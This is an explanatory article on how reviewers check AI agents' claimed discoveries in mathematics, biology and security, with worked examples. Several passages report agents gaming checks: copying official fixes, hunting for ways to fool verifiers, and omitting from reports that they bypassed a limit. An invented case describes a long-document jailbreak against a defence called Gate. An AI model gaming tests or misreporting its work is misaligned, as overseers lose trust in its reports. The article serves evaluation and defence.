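| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
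| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

In the second project, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". An agent would make the same mistake if it tried six attacks on a defence and then declared the defence secure. Nguyen also recognised part of the work from an earlier paper.

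The agents' literature reviews impressed the reviewers, and their starting hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own. The agents also handled all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of computing. They later went wrong by dropping good ideas after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

An AI reviewer that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. These results don't show that the AI reviewer can judge research reliably, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about them.

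The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already chosen their own approach to the question, and had co-authored the study. Each reviewed a different paper, so their agreement can't be measured. Their objections are still specific enough to be convincing, and a second agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. But two questions make a very small sample, since an agent that succeeded on a third of such questions would fail both 44% of the time.

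Kirgis and colleagues describe a related test in the natural sciences by Ahmed and colleagues (2026). The experts in that test had not written the original papers, which makes them more neutral, but the papers were already public, so an agent might have known the answers.

### One acceptance out of how many?

Blind peer review removes the bias against AI, because reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. In 2025, a workshop at an AI conference reviewed three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a later version of The AI Scientist. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. That year, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading language-processing conference, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

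Conference acceptance is a noisy signal of a paper's quality. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The two figures are consistent if each committee accepts about a quarter of submissions. In that case, one-eighth of all submissions are accepted by the first committee and rejected by the second, which is half of the papers the first committee accepts.

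Noise in reviewers' decisions helps anyone who can submit many papers with little effort. Suppose reviewers accept one weak paper in ten. A developer who submits 20 weak papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can announce that one without mentioning the others. The AI Scientist-v2 result is easier to interpret because its developers said how many papers they had submitted.

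### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how the claim quickly proved false.

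Bloom explained that "open" on his website means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

GPT-5's actual work was good, because it found solutions that were unknown to an expert who maintains a list of these problems. The mathematician Terence Tao considers this kind of search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, since it saves time where papers are scattered or use inconsistent terms. Finding an old solution also spares other people from working it out again. In security, a forgotten attack that defeats a new defence would be just as important to the defence's developer as a new attack.

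The mistake was to treat a label on a website as evidence about the whole literature. It would have been easy to avoid, because the papers themselves contained the answer. Readers were lucky that the list had an attentive owner who could correct the claim immediately, since many claims that "nobody has done this" have no such person to correct them.

### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

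In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank hypotheses. One of its best-known tests came from José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London, who study small pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside the shells of viruses. They wanted to know how the same piece could turn up in many species. After years of work, they had found that the pieces can use tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different hosts, but they had not yet published this.

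Penadés gave the question to the co-scientist, and within two days its top hypothesis was the one his team had confirmed. As the BBC reported, he was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't. The system also proposed other explanations, including one his team had not considered and then decided to pursue.

New Scientist reported a few weeks later that the background material for the co-scientist had included a 2023 paper by the same team, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The missing step was that the tails could come from a wider range of viruses than the team had assumed. Penadés said that everything had already been published, but in different bits, and that the system put them together.

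This is a much smaller step than solving a decade-old mystery from scratch, but it is still useful. The team had read its own paper and still needed years to get past its assumption. But the researchers spent much of that time on experiments and already had the evidence that the co-scientist's guess was right, so comparing their years with the agent's two days is misleading.

A known answer made the test easy to grade, but it also meant that someone had chosen a question with a neat answer and selected the background reading. Testing a hypothesis in a new experiment avoids that problem. Robin, a system by the research organisation FutureHouse that appeared in Nature in May 2026, takes this approach. According to Clinical Laboratory International, it pairs agents that search the literature with another that interprets laboratory results and proposes the next experiment.

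### The enzyme that a Copenhagen group already knew

On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. The system, called ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats attracted attention because they resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

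Anthropic's researchers had asked Claude to search public databases for interesting enzymes of this type that nobody had described. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of them in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. People then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a series of separate short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

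A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his group had been studying the same system for four years. According to his account, summarised in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 experimental data that Claude later found. He had also worked with Claude for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

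Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to those conversations. It had acknowledged that the enzyme was already known and claimed only to have discovered the repeats beside it and what they might mean. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* concludes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

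Both accounts can be true. Mestre may have known about the system first, and Claude may still have found it independently in public data. The overlap in data is suspicious only if there were many other datasets to choose from. If few public experiments cover this kind of virus, two groups would probably use the same one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, so several people were looking in the same area.

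The best evidence for independence is the record of the search. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. These findings make it likely that Claude saw the pattern, but they are weaker evidence about why Claude considered it important. A model that had learned about the system in training could have noticed the same repeats and found them more interesting because of that knowledge.

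Mestre's dated drafts could show what he knew and when. Only Anthropic can show what was in the training data, and an outside audit would be more convincing than the company's own statement. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts. If that model also picked out ART, the discovery could be explained without the drafts. If it didn't, that would be little evidence that the drafts were needed, because a model that old might be too weak to find ART anyway.

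For now, "previously unpublished" is a safer description than "previously unknown". The medical promise is even more speculative. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released, but nobody has shown that ART can edit a gene.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results in fields from number theory to theoretical computer science. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions, including a result related to the Riemann hypothesis that people had edited for readability.

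The claims are extraordinary. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, they include solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list that AI systems ranked, and at least three results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. These are the figures for the whole release:

| | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Groups of results | 372 |
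| Problems that OpenAI claims to have solved fully | 63% |
| Problems with only special cases solved | 27% |
| Results with a complete proof in Lean | 42% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn within a day | 3 |
| Manuscripts revised | 14 |

Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. If 42% of the 372 main results have such a proof, about 156 do and 216 don't. A Lean proof is strong evidence, but someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this.

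OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, included a Lean proof and an accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

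The three manuscripts were withdrawn because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI says its own audit found the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a Scientific American report that experts had detected it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that the corrections to the other 14 concerned proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

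Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but the error rate could be higher than 0.4% because most of the manuscripts had not been thoroughly checked. An OpenAI representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be right or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among those without a Lean proof.

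Confirmation has been slow. At the end of November, Infobae still reported that about 42% of the results had Lean proofs, so either formalisation had barely advanced or the figure was out of date. Even at one week per result, one expert would need more than four years to check the other 216. The independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted before the release had not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

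Poor writing slows expert review. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the solution to one of his favourite problems. A proof that no expert can follow may still be correct, and a Lean proof can establish that it is, but mathematicians can't learn much from it until someone explains it.

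Michael Douglas of Harvard, by contrast, thinks the release began a new era for mathematics. The argument for publishing everything at once is that hundreds of experts can start checking and using the results immediately, instead of waiting for a company to work through them. Even a flawed proof can contain an idea that someone needs. This is a good argument if readers know which parts nobody has checked. OpenAI did describe the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some might be wrong.

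It is also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the more specialised questions and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If a model decided which problems were open, the list could contain the same kind of mistake as the Erdős announcement, on a much larger scale. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so it can't detect that a theorem was already known.

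OpenAI changed its approach for three more results on 26 October. One is a claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computing problems must take to solve. The reviewers include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, according to Inc. Russia. They asked OpenAI to publish the argument and its Lean version immediately. A 1,147-page physics proof will stay private until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct. Choosing expert readers in advance is clearly better than leaving hundreds of papers to whoever has time to read them, but outsiders can't check the physics proof while it is private.

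### Who deserves the credit?

In science, credit for a discovery usually goes to whoever publishes it first. By that rule, the Erdős solutions belong to the people who wrote the old papers, and Anthropic can claim the first description of ART unless an earlier one turns up. The rule works less well when rivals might see each other's unfinished work, as when a company that competes with researchers also runs the service they use to write their drafts.

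The Navier–Stokes solution led to a more direct accusation. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing to finish the solution. OpenAI denies this. Earlier, Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported accusations over ten results that the company had released in August.

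A reader can't settle such a dispute by comparing the final papers, because similar ideas can arise independently. The answer depends on which material the model could read, and the company holds that record. Readers can reasonably expect a company that claims an independent discovery to keep the record and let an outsider inspect it.

Borrowing from published work is easier to deal with when the sources are known. The agents in *Claudini* mostly recombined 33 published methods, but the researchers had supplied those methods, so the sources were clear. The proposals that Gupta and Pruthi studied did not identify their sources. An agent has no reputation to gain by hiding a source, and it may not be able to tell which paper an idea came from. The person who publishes its work has less excuse, since readers will assume that an uncredited idea is the author's own. Citation may be improving.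 Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought that the OpenAI manuscripts he looked at were better at citing other authors.

The group reviewing the exponential time result published an open letter asking how the field should credit people who verify and explain an AI's discoveries, and what rules should govern early access to those discoveries. A mathematician who spends three months making an AI's proof understandable may get less credit than for a modest theorem of their own, so few will volunteer. The Association for Human Mathematics has gone further and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

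### The results that nobody announces

A single case can show that a model is able to solve a hard open problem, or that a company's checks can fail to catch a false claim before it is announced. Public cases don't show how often agents succeed, because they are not a random sample.

Companies can easily leave out failures when they announce discoveries. According to Infobae, Sutherland demanded that OpenAI also publish the thousands of problems its model couldn't solve. The 372 groups amount to about 9% of the 4,000 problems, or 6% counting only full solutions. The true success rate may be higher, since OpenAI published only what it considered significant, or lower if many of the proofs turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's announcement similarly concerned one of the 20 candidates its agents had selected, and what happened to the other 19 would be better evidence of the agents' judgment.

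Examples that developers choose to showcase can also borrow heavily from existing work. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, source authors confirmed heavy borrowing in five of the 14 examples that developers had chosen to publish, compared with seven of the 36 new proposals. The numbers are too small to show that the showcase examples were worse, but there is no sign that selection had removed the copies.

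Successes also go unreported. A researcher who uses an agent to find a forgotten paper will normally cite the paper and not mention the agent. Mestre used Claude in his own research for three years, and any help it gave him would not have appeared on a list of AI discoveries. But disputes attract reporters, which can make agents seem both more spectacular and less reliable than they are in everyday use.

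Experts can also expect too much or too little of agents. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiment, they asked twelve collaborators to predict the outcome. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and neither of the two papers did. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents fixed every technical problem except one bug in the harness.

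## How a reviewer checks a claimed discovery

An agent's report usually mixes together the questions of whether a result is real, whether it matters and whether it is new. A reviewer can answer them separately, starting with quick checks to rule out bad claims before spending days on them. Two invented cases illustrate this.

In one example, an agent reports a "critical" flaw in version 4.2 of a photo-album program. It claims that anyone can take over the server by uploading a malformed image. In another, an agent reports that a jailbreak defence called Gate stops working when a harmful request follows a long document. It claims that the document raises the attack success rate from 10% to 85% and that nobody has published this.

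### Restate the claim so that it can fail

The claim "Gate is vulnerable to long inputs" can hardly be wrong, because some long input will get past almost any defence. A testable version specifies the model, the version of Gate, the length of the document and the rule for counting a success. It also sets a threshold in advance, for example that the claim fails if the success rate on new requests rises by less than 20 points.

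The photo-album report claims that an uploaded image crashes the server under default settings, and that an attacker can use the crash to run code on the server. The reviewer should test the two claims separately, because a crash often gives an attacker no further control.

GitHub Security Lab, a team that looks for flaws in open-source software, has its agents do part of this work. According to GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, the agent must name the file and line, describe a realistic attack and explain what the attacker would gain. In one program, an agent noticed that people with read-only access to a document could make an editable copy. It decided this was not a flaw because they could already copy and paste the text.

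Writing the claim down before the test also prevents confusion afterwards. 1Password, which makes a password manager, studied how well AI models repair complex flaws and has published two versions of its starting hypothesis. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, expected the models to fail more than 30% of the time. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the hypothesis as a success rate above 67%, or a failure rate below 33%. Most of the repairs failed, which confirms the first version and refutes the second.

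### Reproduce the result without the agent

The reviewer should start with a fresh copy of the software and follow only the written instructions, because the agent's workspace may contain a changed setting or a leftover file that makes the demonstration work. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), therefore stresses that AI-assisted reports should include a proof of concept and a patch.

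GitHub's researchers reproduce findings by hand. When an agent reported that the messaging program Rocket.Chat accepted any password in one type of installation, they set one up, wrote a program to log in, and confirmed the report. The code started to check the password but treated the check as a success without waiting for the result.

The researchers also checked 91 findings from about 40 code repositories by hand and couldn't reproduce 20 of them. These 20 reports cited real code and gave attack steps that the researchers could follow. In many cases, something outside the code blocked the attack, such as a browser protection. In others, the agent had missed one of several login checks. A reviewer who only read the reports would probably have accepted many of these 20 findings.

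A program can replay the findings when there are too many to test by hand. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes a check for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider send commands to a database. The agent must supply one web request that makes the database wait one second and another that makes it wait five. A separate program sends both and times the replies, so a persuasive description isn't enough to pass. Dolan-Gavitt warns that agents look for ways to fool such checks, because cheating is easier than finding a new flaw.

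A failed reproduction doesn't always refute the claim. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a study in which Northwestern University researchers asked AI agents to repair 112 real security bugs. Telling the agents how to build and test the software raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. A human reviewer with the wrong setup could similarly fail to reproduce a correct finding and reject it.

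In the photo-album case, the image crashes the program in all 20 tries, but only when the reviewer runs the agent's test program. Uploading the same image through the website does nothing. In the Gate case, the reviewer repeats the attack on 100 of the agent's own requests, scores the results with the agent's judge, and gets 83 successes, close to the reported 85%.

### Ask what the automatic check measures

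A crash may not be a security flaw, for instance if only an administrator can cause it, and many serious flaws never cause a crash. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) covers 14,090 findings by NOVA, a system built by the security company Palo Alto Networks and unrelated to the mathematical model of the same name. About 92% were types of flaws that usually don't crash the program, such as missing permission checks. Someone has to define what counts as a violation before a tool can detect these flaws.

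The definition can be too loose or too strict. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of a flaw that lets outsiders read files on a server. A loose check accepts a request that returns one well-known file, but lets through more false alarms. A strict check requires a program that can fetch any file the checker names, but rejects some real flaws, perhaps because they expose only certain files.

Checks on repairs have the same weakness. In the Northwestern study, the newest Claude model stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the tests that the maintainers had written for their own fix only about 61% of the time. For one bug in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, one repair corrected the logic, while another rejected any unusual input, which stopped the crash but broke calls that PHP should handle. Both repairs passed PHP's existing tests. The maintainers' tests can also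 give the wrong result, and they failed one correct repair because the agent had added a test that clashed with their file.

For the photo album, the reviewer finds that the website rejects images wider than 10,000 pixels. The agent's test program skipped that limit. If an administrator raises the limit, an upload does crash the server, so the flaw is real but affects fewer installations than the agent claimed. In the Gate case, the judge counted every reply without a refusal as a success. Two people read the 83 "successes" and find that 36 are rambling summaries of the document, which leaves 47.

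### What a proof checker confirms

Mathematical claims allow a much stronger automatic check. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a small program called the kernel examines every step and accepts it only if it follows from the definitions, results already proved or a stated assumption. A reviewer therefore has to trust the kernel but not the author. The reviewer should also have Lean list the assumptions, since an author can assume the difficult part or leave a placeholder where a proof should be.

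The kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what the author claims. Suppose someone wants to prove that a sorting program works, and states the theorem as "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Definitions can mislead too. In Lean's standard natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula may not mean what it does on paper. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, "Every defence with properties A and B stops all attacks" is easy to prove if no defence can have both properties.

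An expert has to read the theorem's statement in Lean and the definitions it depends on, which are often much shorter than the proof. It also helps to ask for a proof that at least one interesting example meets the theorem's conditions. If the Lean proof comes with a written paper, someone has to check that the two make the same argument, as the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof showed.

A proof could show that the photo album's resizing code never writes outside its own memory, provided the formal description matches the real program. The Gate claim is about how often a model misbehaves, so the reviewer needs an experiment to check it.

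### Use controls and cases the agent hasn't seen

A control repeats the test without the supposed cause. In the photo-album case, the reviewer raises the limit and uploads a normal image of the same size. The server doesn't crash, so the malformed part of the original image causes the crash, not its size alone.

For Gate, the reviewer uses 100 requests that the agent never saw and tests each of them four ways, with people judging the replies:

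| | Request alone | After a long document |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on | 12% succeed | 41% succeed |
| Gate off | 24% succeed | 82% succeed |

With Gate on, the document raises the success rate by 29 points, with a margin of error of about 12. That passes the 20-point threshold, though the true increase could be somewhat smaller than 20. But Gate stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, with or without the document. The agent found a real effect but attributed it to Gate, when the document seems to weaken the model itself. Rewriting Gate would leave the main problem in place.

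When an agent proposes a repair, the held-out cases are attacks other than the one it was given. Meta's AutoPatchBench benchmark (2025) tests repairs with many new inputs and with differential testing, which compares how two versions of a program behave on the same input. After a two-month response to serious flaws in PHP, OpenAI similarly proposed that maintainers and their partners use leading models to look for related flaws and ways around a patch before releasing it (Help Net Security, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, 2026).

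### Judge severity separately from truth

A finding can be real without being important. Of GitHub's 91 findings, the researchers couldn't reproduce 20, 52 were real but too minor to report, and 19 were worth reporting. The agent's precision was therefore 78% if every real problem counts, but 21% if only problems worth a maintainer's time count.

GitHub later added an agent to remove minor findings. The agent removed about half of them, along with a couple of borderline findings that the researchers had reported. If it removed no false alarms, the share of findings worth reporting would have risen only from 21% to about 27%.

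OpenSSF warns that AI tools tend to inflate severity scores, but a first rating can also be too low. Jay Gazlay of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said his team used a leading model to turn a fairly minor flaw into a way of running code remotely, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He still thinks people can safely ignore most flaws, and he wants proof of a flaw's impact before he tells anyone to act.

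A reviewer should rate a flaw on what someone has demonstrated and note separately what remains possible. The photo-album flaw lets a user crash a server if an administrator has raised the image limit, and the server restarts within seconds, so it merits a medium rating at most. The agent's "critical" rating depends on using the crash to run code, which nobody has shown can be done. Because success would raise the rating so much, a specialist should spend some time trying before the team settles on medium.

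The long-document attack deserves more attention than the agent's report suggests, even though its success rate is half what the agent claimed. The model's users are exposed to it whether or not they use Gate.

### Search for earlier work and ask specialists

A reviewer who starts from the agent's reading list will tend to miss what the agent missed. The reviewer should search different databases with different words, ideally writing the queries before seeing the agent's.

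Public records are a particularly weak test of whether a software flaw is new. Only 85 of NOVA's 14,090 findings matched a public record, and most of those became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. Other people may have already reported some of the remaining 14,005 privately. Palo Alto Networks hasn't named any affected project, so outsiders can't check whether those findings are new or even real.

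A discovery often duplicates one that hasn't been made public. Calif and Wiz independently found the same flaw in PHP, Calif with the help of an OpenAI model. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, said that its private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. For software, the maintainer is therefore the most useful specialist to ask, because maintainers can see the private reports.

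The photo-album maintainer has no earlier report of this crash. Public records show that the project fixed a similar mistake three years ago in its code for another image format, so the agent has found a new instance of a known kind of mistake.

The reviewer's search on Gate finds nothing, but a specialist in long inputs recognises the effect under another name and remembers a paper that showed it in other models. Asking a specialist what they would call the effect helps because it gives the agent and the reviewer the search terms they lacked.

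### What a published hash proves

A published hash can help settle who had a finding first. Anthropic records each software flaw in a fixed order and spacing, so the same contents always produce the same text. The record includes the project, the version and location of the faulty code, the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and a separate hash of the proof of concept. Until disclosure, Anthropic publishes only the record's hash, a fingerprint that readers can later use to check that the record hasn't changed.

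The record also keeps the original severity ratings. If an outside security firm later revises its rating, Anthropic shows the new rating beside the original.

The hash commits the finder to those details at the date of publication. It doesn't show that they are true, because a false report can also be hashed, or that they were new, because somebody else may have found the flaw earlier and kept quiet. It also doesn't answer Schneier's objection to taking Anthropic's results on trust, since nobody can inspect the details until Anthropic releases them.

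The date is only as reliable as the place where the hash appeared, so an independent archive is better evidence than the finder's own website. A finder could also publish hashes of 1,000 guesses and reveal only the three that were right. Anthropic's rule against removing hashes from its ledger makes this easier to detect, because readers can count the entries it withdrew or never revealed.

Palo Alto Networks could have used hashes to prove that NOVA found flaws weeks before they became public. A hash of 1Password's hypothesis, published before its experiment, would have shown which version came first.

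### Read the log

The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, points out that an agent's report is its most polished output but may not be its most informative. The report can leave out failed attempts and present a guess as fact. The log gives a better idea of what the agent read, how many things it tried, and whether it changed the test.

In the Northwestern study, one agent downloaded the official fix within its first four actions. Another found a related fix in the project's history and copied it almost line for line. A third read a configuration file that pointed to the answer, then made changes identical to the official fix. A reviewer who saw only the results would have thought all three agents had programmed well.

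A competent developer would search a project's history for an existing repair, and a maintainer who wants a working repair has no reason to object if an agent does the same. But the search invalidates a test of whether the agent could have found the repair itself. 1Password had an AI model read the transcripts of its 6,480 attempts and excluded 400, about 6%, in which the agent appeared to have looked for the official repair.

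The photo-album log shows that the agent first tried the website, saw it reject the image, and then wrote a test program that avoided the limit. The agent left this out of its report. The Gate log shows that the agent tried 60 documents and reported the most successful one, which helps explain why the reported result was so high. It also shows that the agent had opened the earlier paper's abstract. Even a complete log can't rule out rediscovery, because it doesn't record what the model learned in training.

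### Record the verdict with its uncertainty

A single "valid" or "invalid" would lose most of what the reviewer has learned. A useful record answers each question separately:

| | Photo-album flaw | Long-document attack |
|---|---|---|
| Is the effect real? | Yes, 20 crashes in 20 tries | Yes, a rise of 29 points, give or take 12 |
| Is the claim right as stated? | Only where an administrator has raised the limit | No, the document weakens the model, not Gate |
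| How serious is it? | Medium, 75% sure | High, 70% sure |
| Is it new? | A new case of a known mistake, 80% sure | Only the measurement with Gate, 90% sure |
| What would change the verdict? | A demonstration that the crash lets an attacker run code | A larger test in which Gate stops clearly fewer than half of the attacks |

The percentages are the reviewer's own judgments. They are more useful than "probably", because the team can later compare them with what happened and learn whether its reviewers are overconfident. If there are too many findings to assess this way, the team can do it for a random sample.

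### Agents that check other agents

Many teams have agents do the first round of checking. In GitHub's system, one task is to suggest the kinds of flaw a program might contain. Another, which starts without the earlier conversation, is to check those suggestions, with instructions to treat them as speculation and accept that there may be no flaw. This check rejected 864 of 1,003 suggestions. Removing duplicates from the other 139 left 91 findings. People checked these and found that 71 were real.

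That saved the researchers a lot of work, but GitHub doesn't report how many of the 864 rejected suggestions were real flaws. A team could estimate that number by having a person check a random sample of the rejections.

Cloudflare has some of its agents try to disprove each finding, and a fresh agent then compares the surviving ones with the source code. This kind of adversarial checking can also dismiss a real flaw if the first report is vague, as Microsoft's MDASH did in one CyberGym task.

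Voting helps if the voters make different mistakes. Suppose three agents each judge 80% of findings correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or about 90%

Now suppose that all three share a misunderstanding that makes them wrong about the same 10% of findings. Their other errors are independent, and each agent is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is then right about 87% of the time, and adding more agents of the same kind cannot raise this above 90%. Claude models made a shared mistake like this in Snyk's test, where they raised the false alarm about the printing function every time.

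Using models from different companies may help, but they can still miss the same mistakes. In 1Password's study, a Claude model and an OpenAI model each graded its own repairs and the other's. Mierczuk and colleagues found that the two models differed systematically in how they graded their own work, so the researchers averaged the grades and had people review disagreements. Averaging reduces the effect of a lenient grader, but people won't review a mistake that both models miss.

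A validator is most useful when it brings different evidence. For example, replaying a claimed attack in running software can reveal a browser protection that ten agents reading the same source code would miss.

### People who trust the agent too much

Human reviewers may adopt some of an agent's mistakes if they read its reasoning first. That could be why experts who had seen PaperQA2's reasoning agreed with it more often than those who hadn't. But the two groups judged different sets of claims, so the difference in agreement doesn't measure over-trust. A direct test would give both groups the same claims.

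The reviewer's instructions also affect what the reviewer finds. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume plagiarism, and these experts found copying that others had missed but also raised some false alarms. A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to examine the evidence and write a provisional verdict before reading the agent's conclusion and severity rating.

Over-trust is harder to avoid when reviewers are short of time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, the security address for OpenSSL, the encryption library, received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. If each took four hours, as in the earlier false-alarm example, 70 would take 280 hours a month, almost two people's full working time.

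Over 12 months, OpenSSL received a little over 400 reports, and 43 of them led to a published CVE. The other reports took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because ruling out an exploit is often harder than confirming one.

GitHub tries to take on this work itself. GitHub researcher Peter Stöckli explains in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* that a person validates every report before it goes out. Each report includes a proof of concept and usually comes from the researcher's own account, so the maintainer knows whom to ask. The researchers also help write and test the fix.

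Stöckli thinks this contributes to the team's 95% fix rate. The rate is far higher than in Anthropic's programme, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because GitHub sends far fewer reports and generally reports only serious flaws.

### The dispute over AI-written fixes

A maintainer who receives a finding with a repair attached has to check the repair too, and 1Password's study suggests that this may save less work than it seems. Its researchers chose six recently published flaws whose official repairs involved several files, functions or routes through the code. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each made 540 attempts at every flaw. After the exclusions for suspected cheating, these were the results for 6,080 repairs:

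| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the repairs in the first two rows were fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous code without making that code safe. An attempt cost $2 to $3, not counting the time a person needed to confirm that the repair was complete. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a complex repair often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one.

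Trail of Bits, a security company, called the study misleading in September 2026. Wheeler summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a newer OpenSSF guide. Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong repair or forbade them to test their work, and the models ran at their default settings instead of their highest. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 repairs, or 86%, blocked the attack 1Password had supplied. It acknowledged that this figure greatly overstates success, since a repair can block one attack and still be incomplete.

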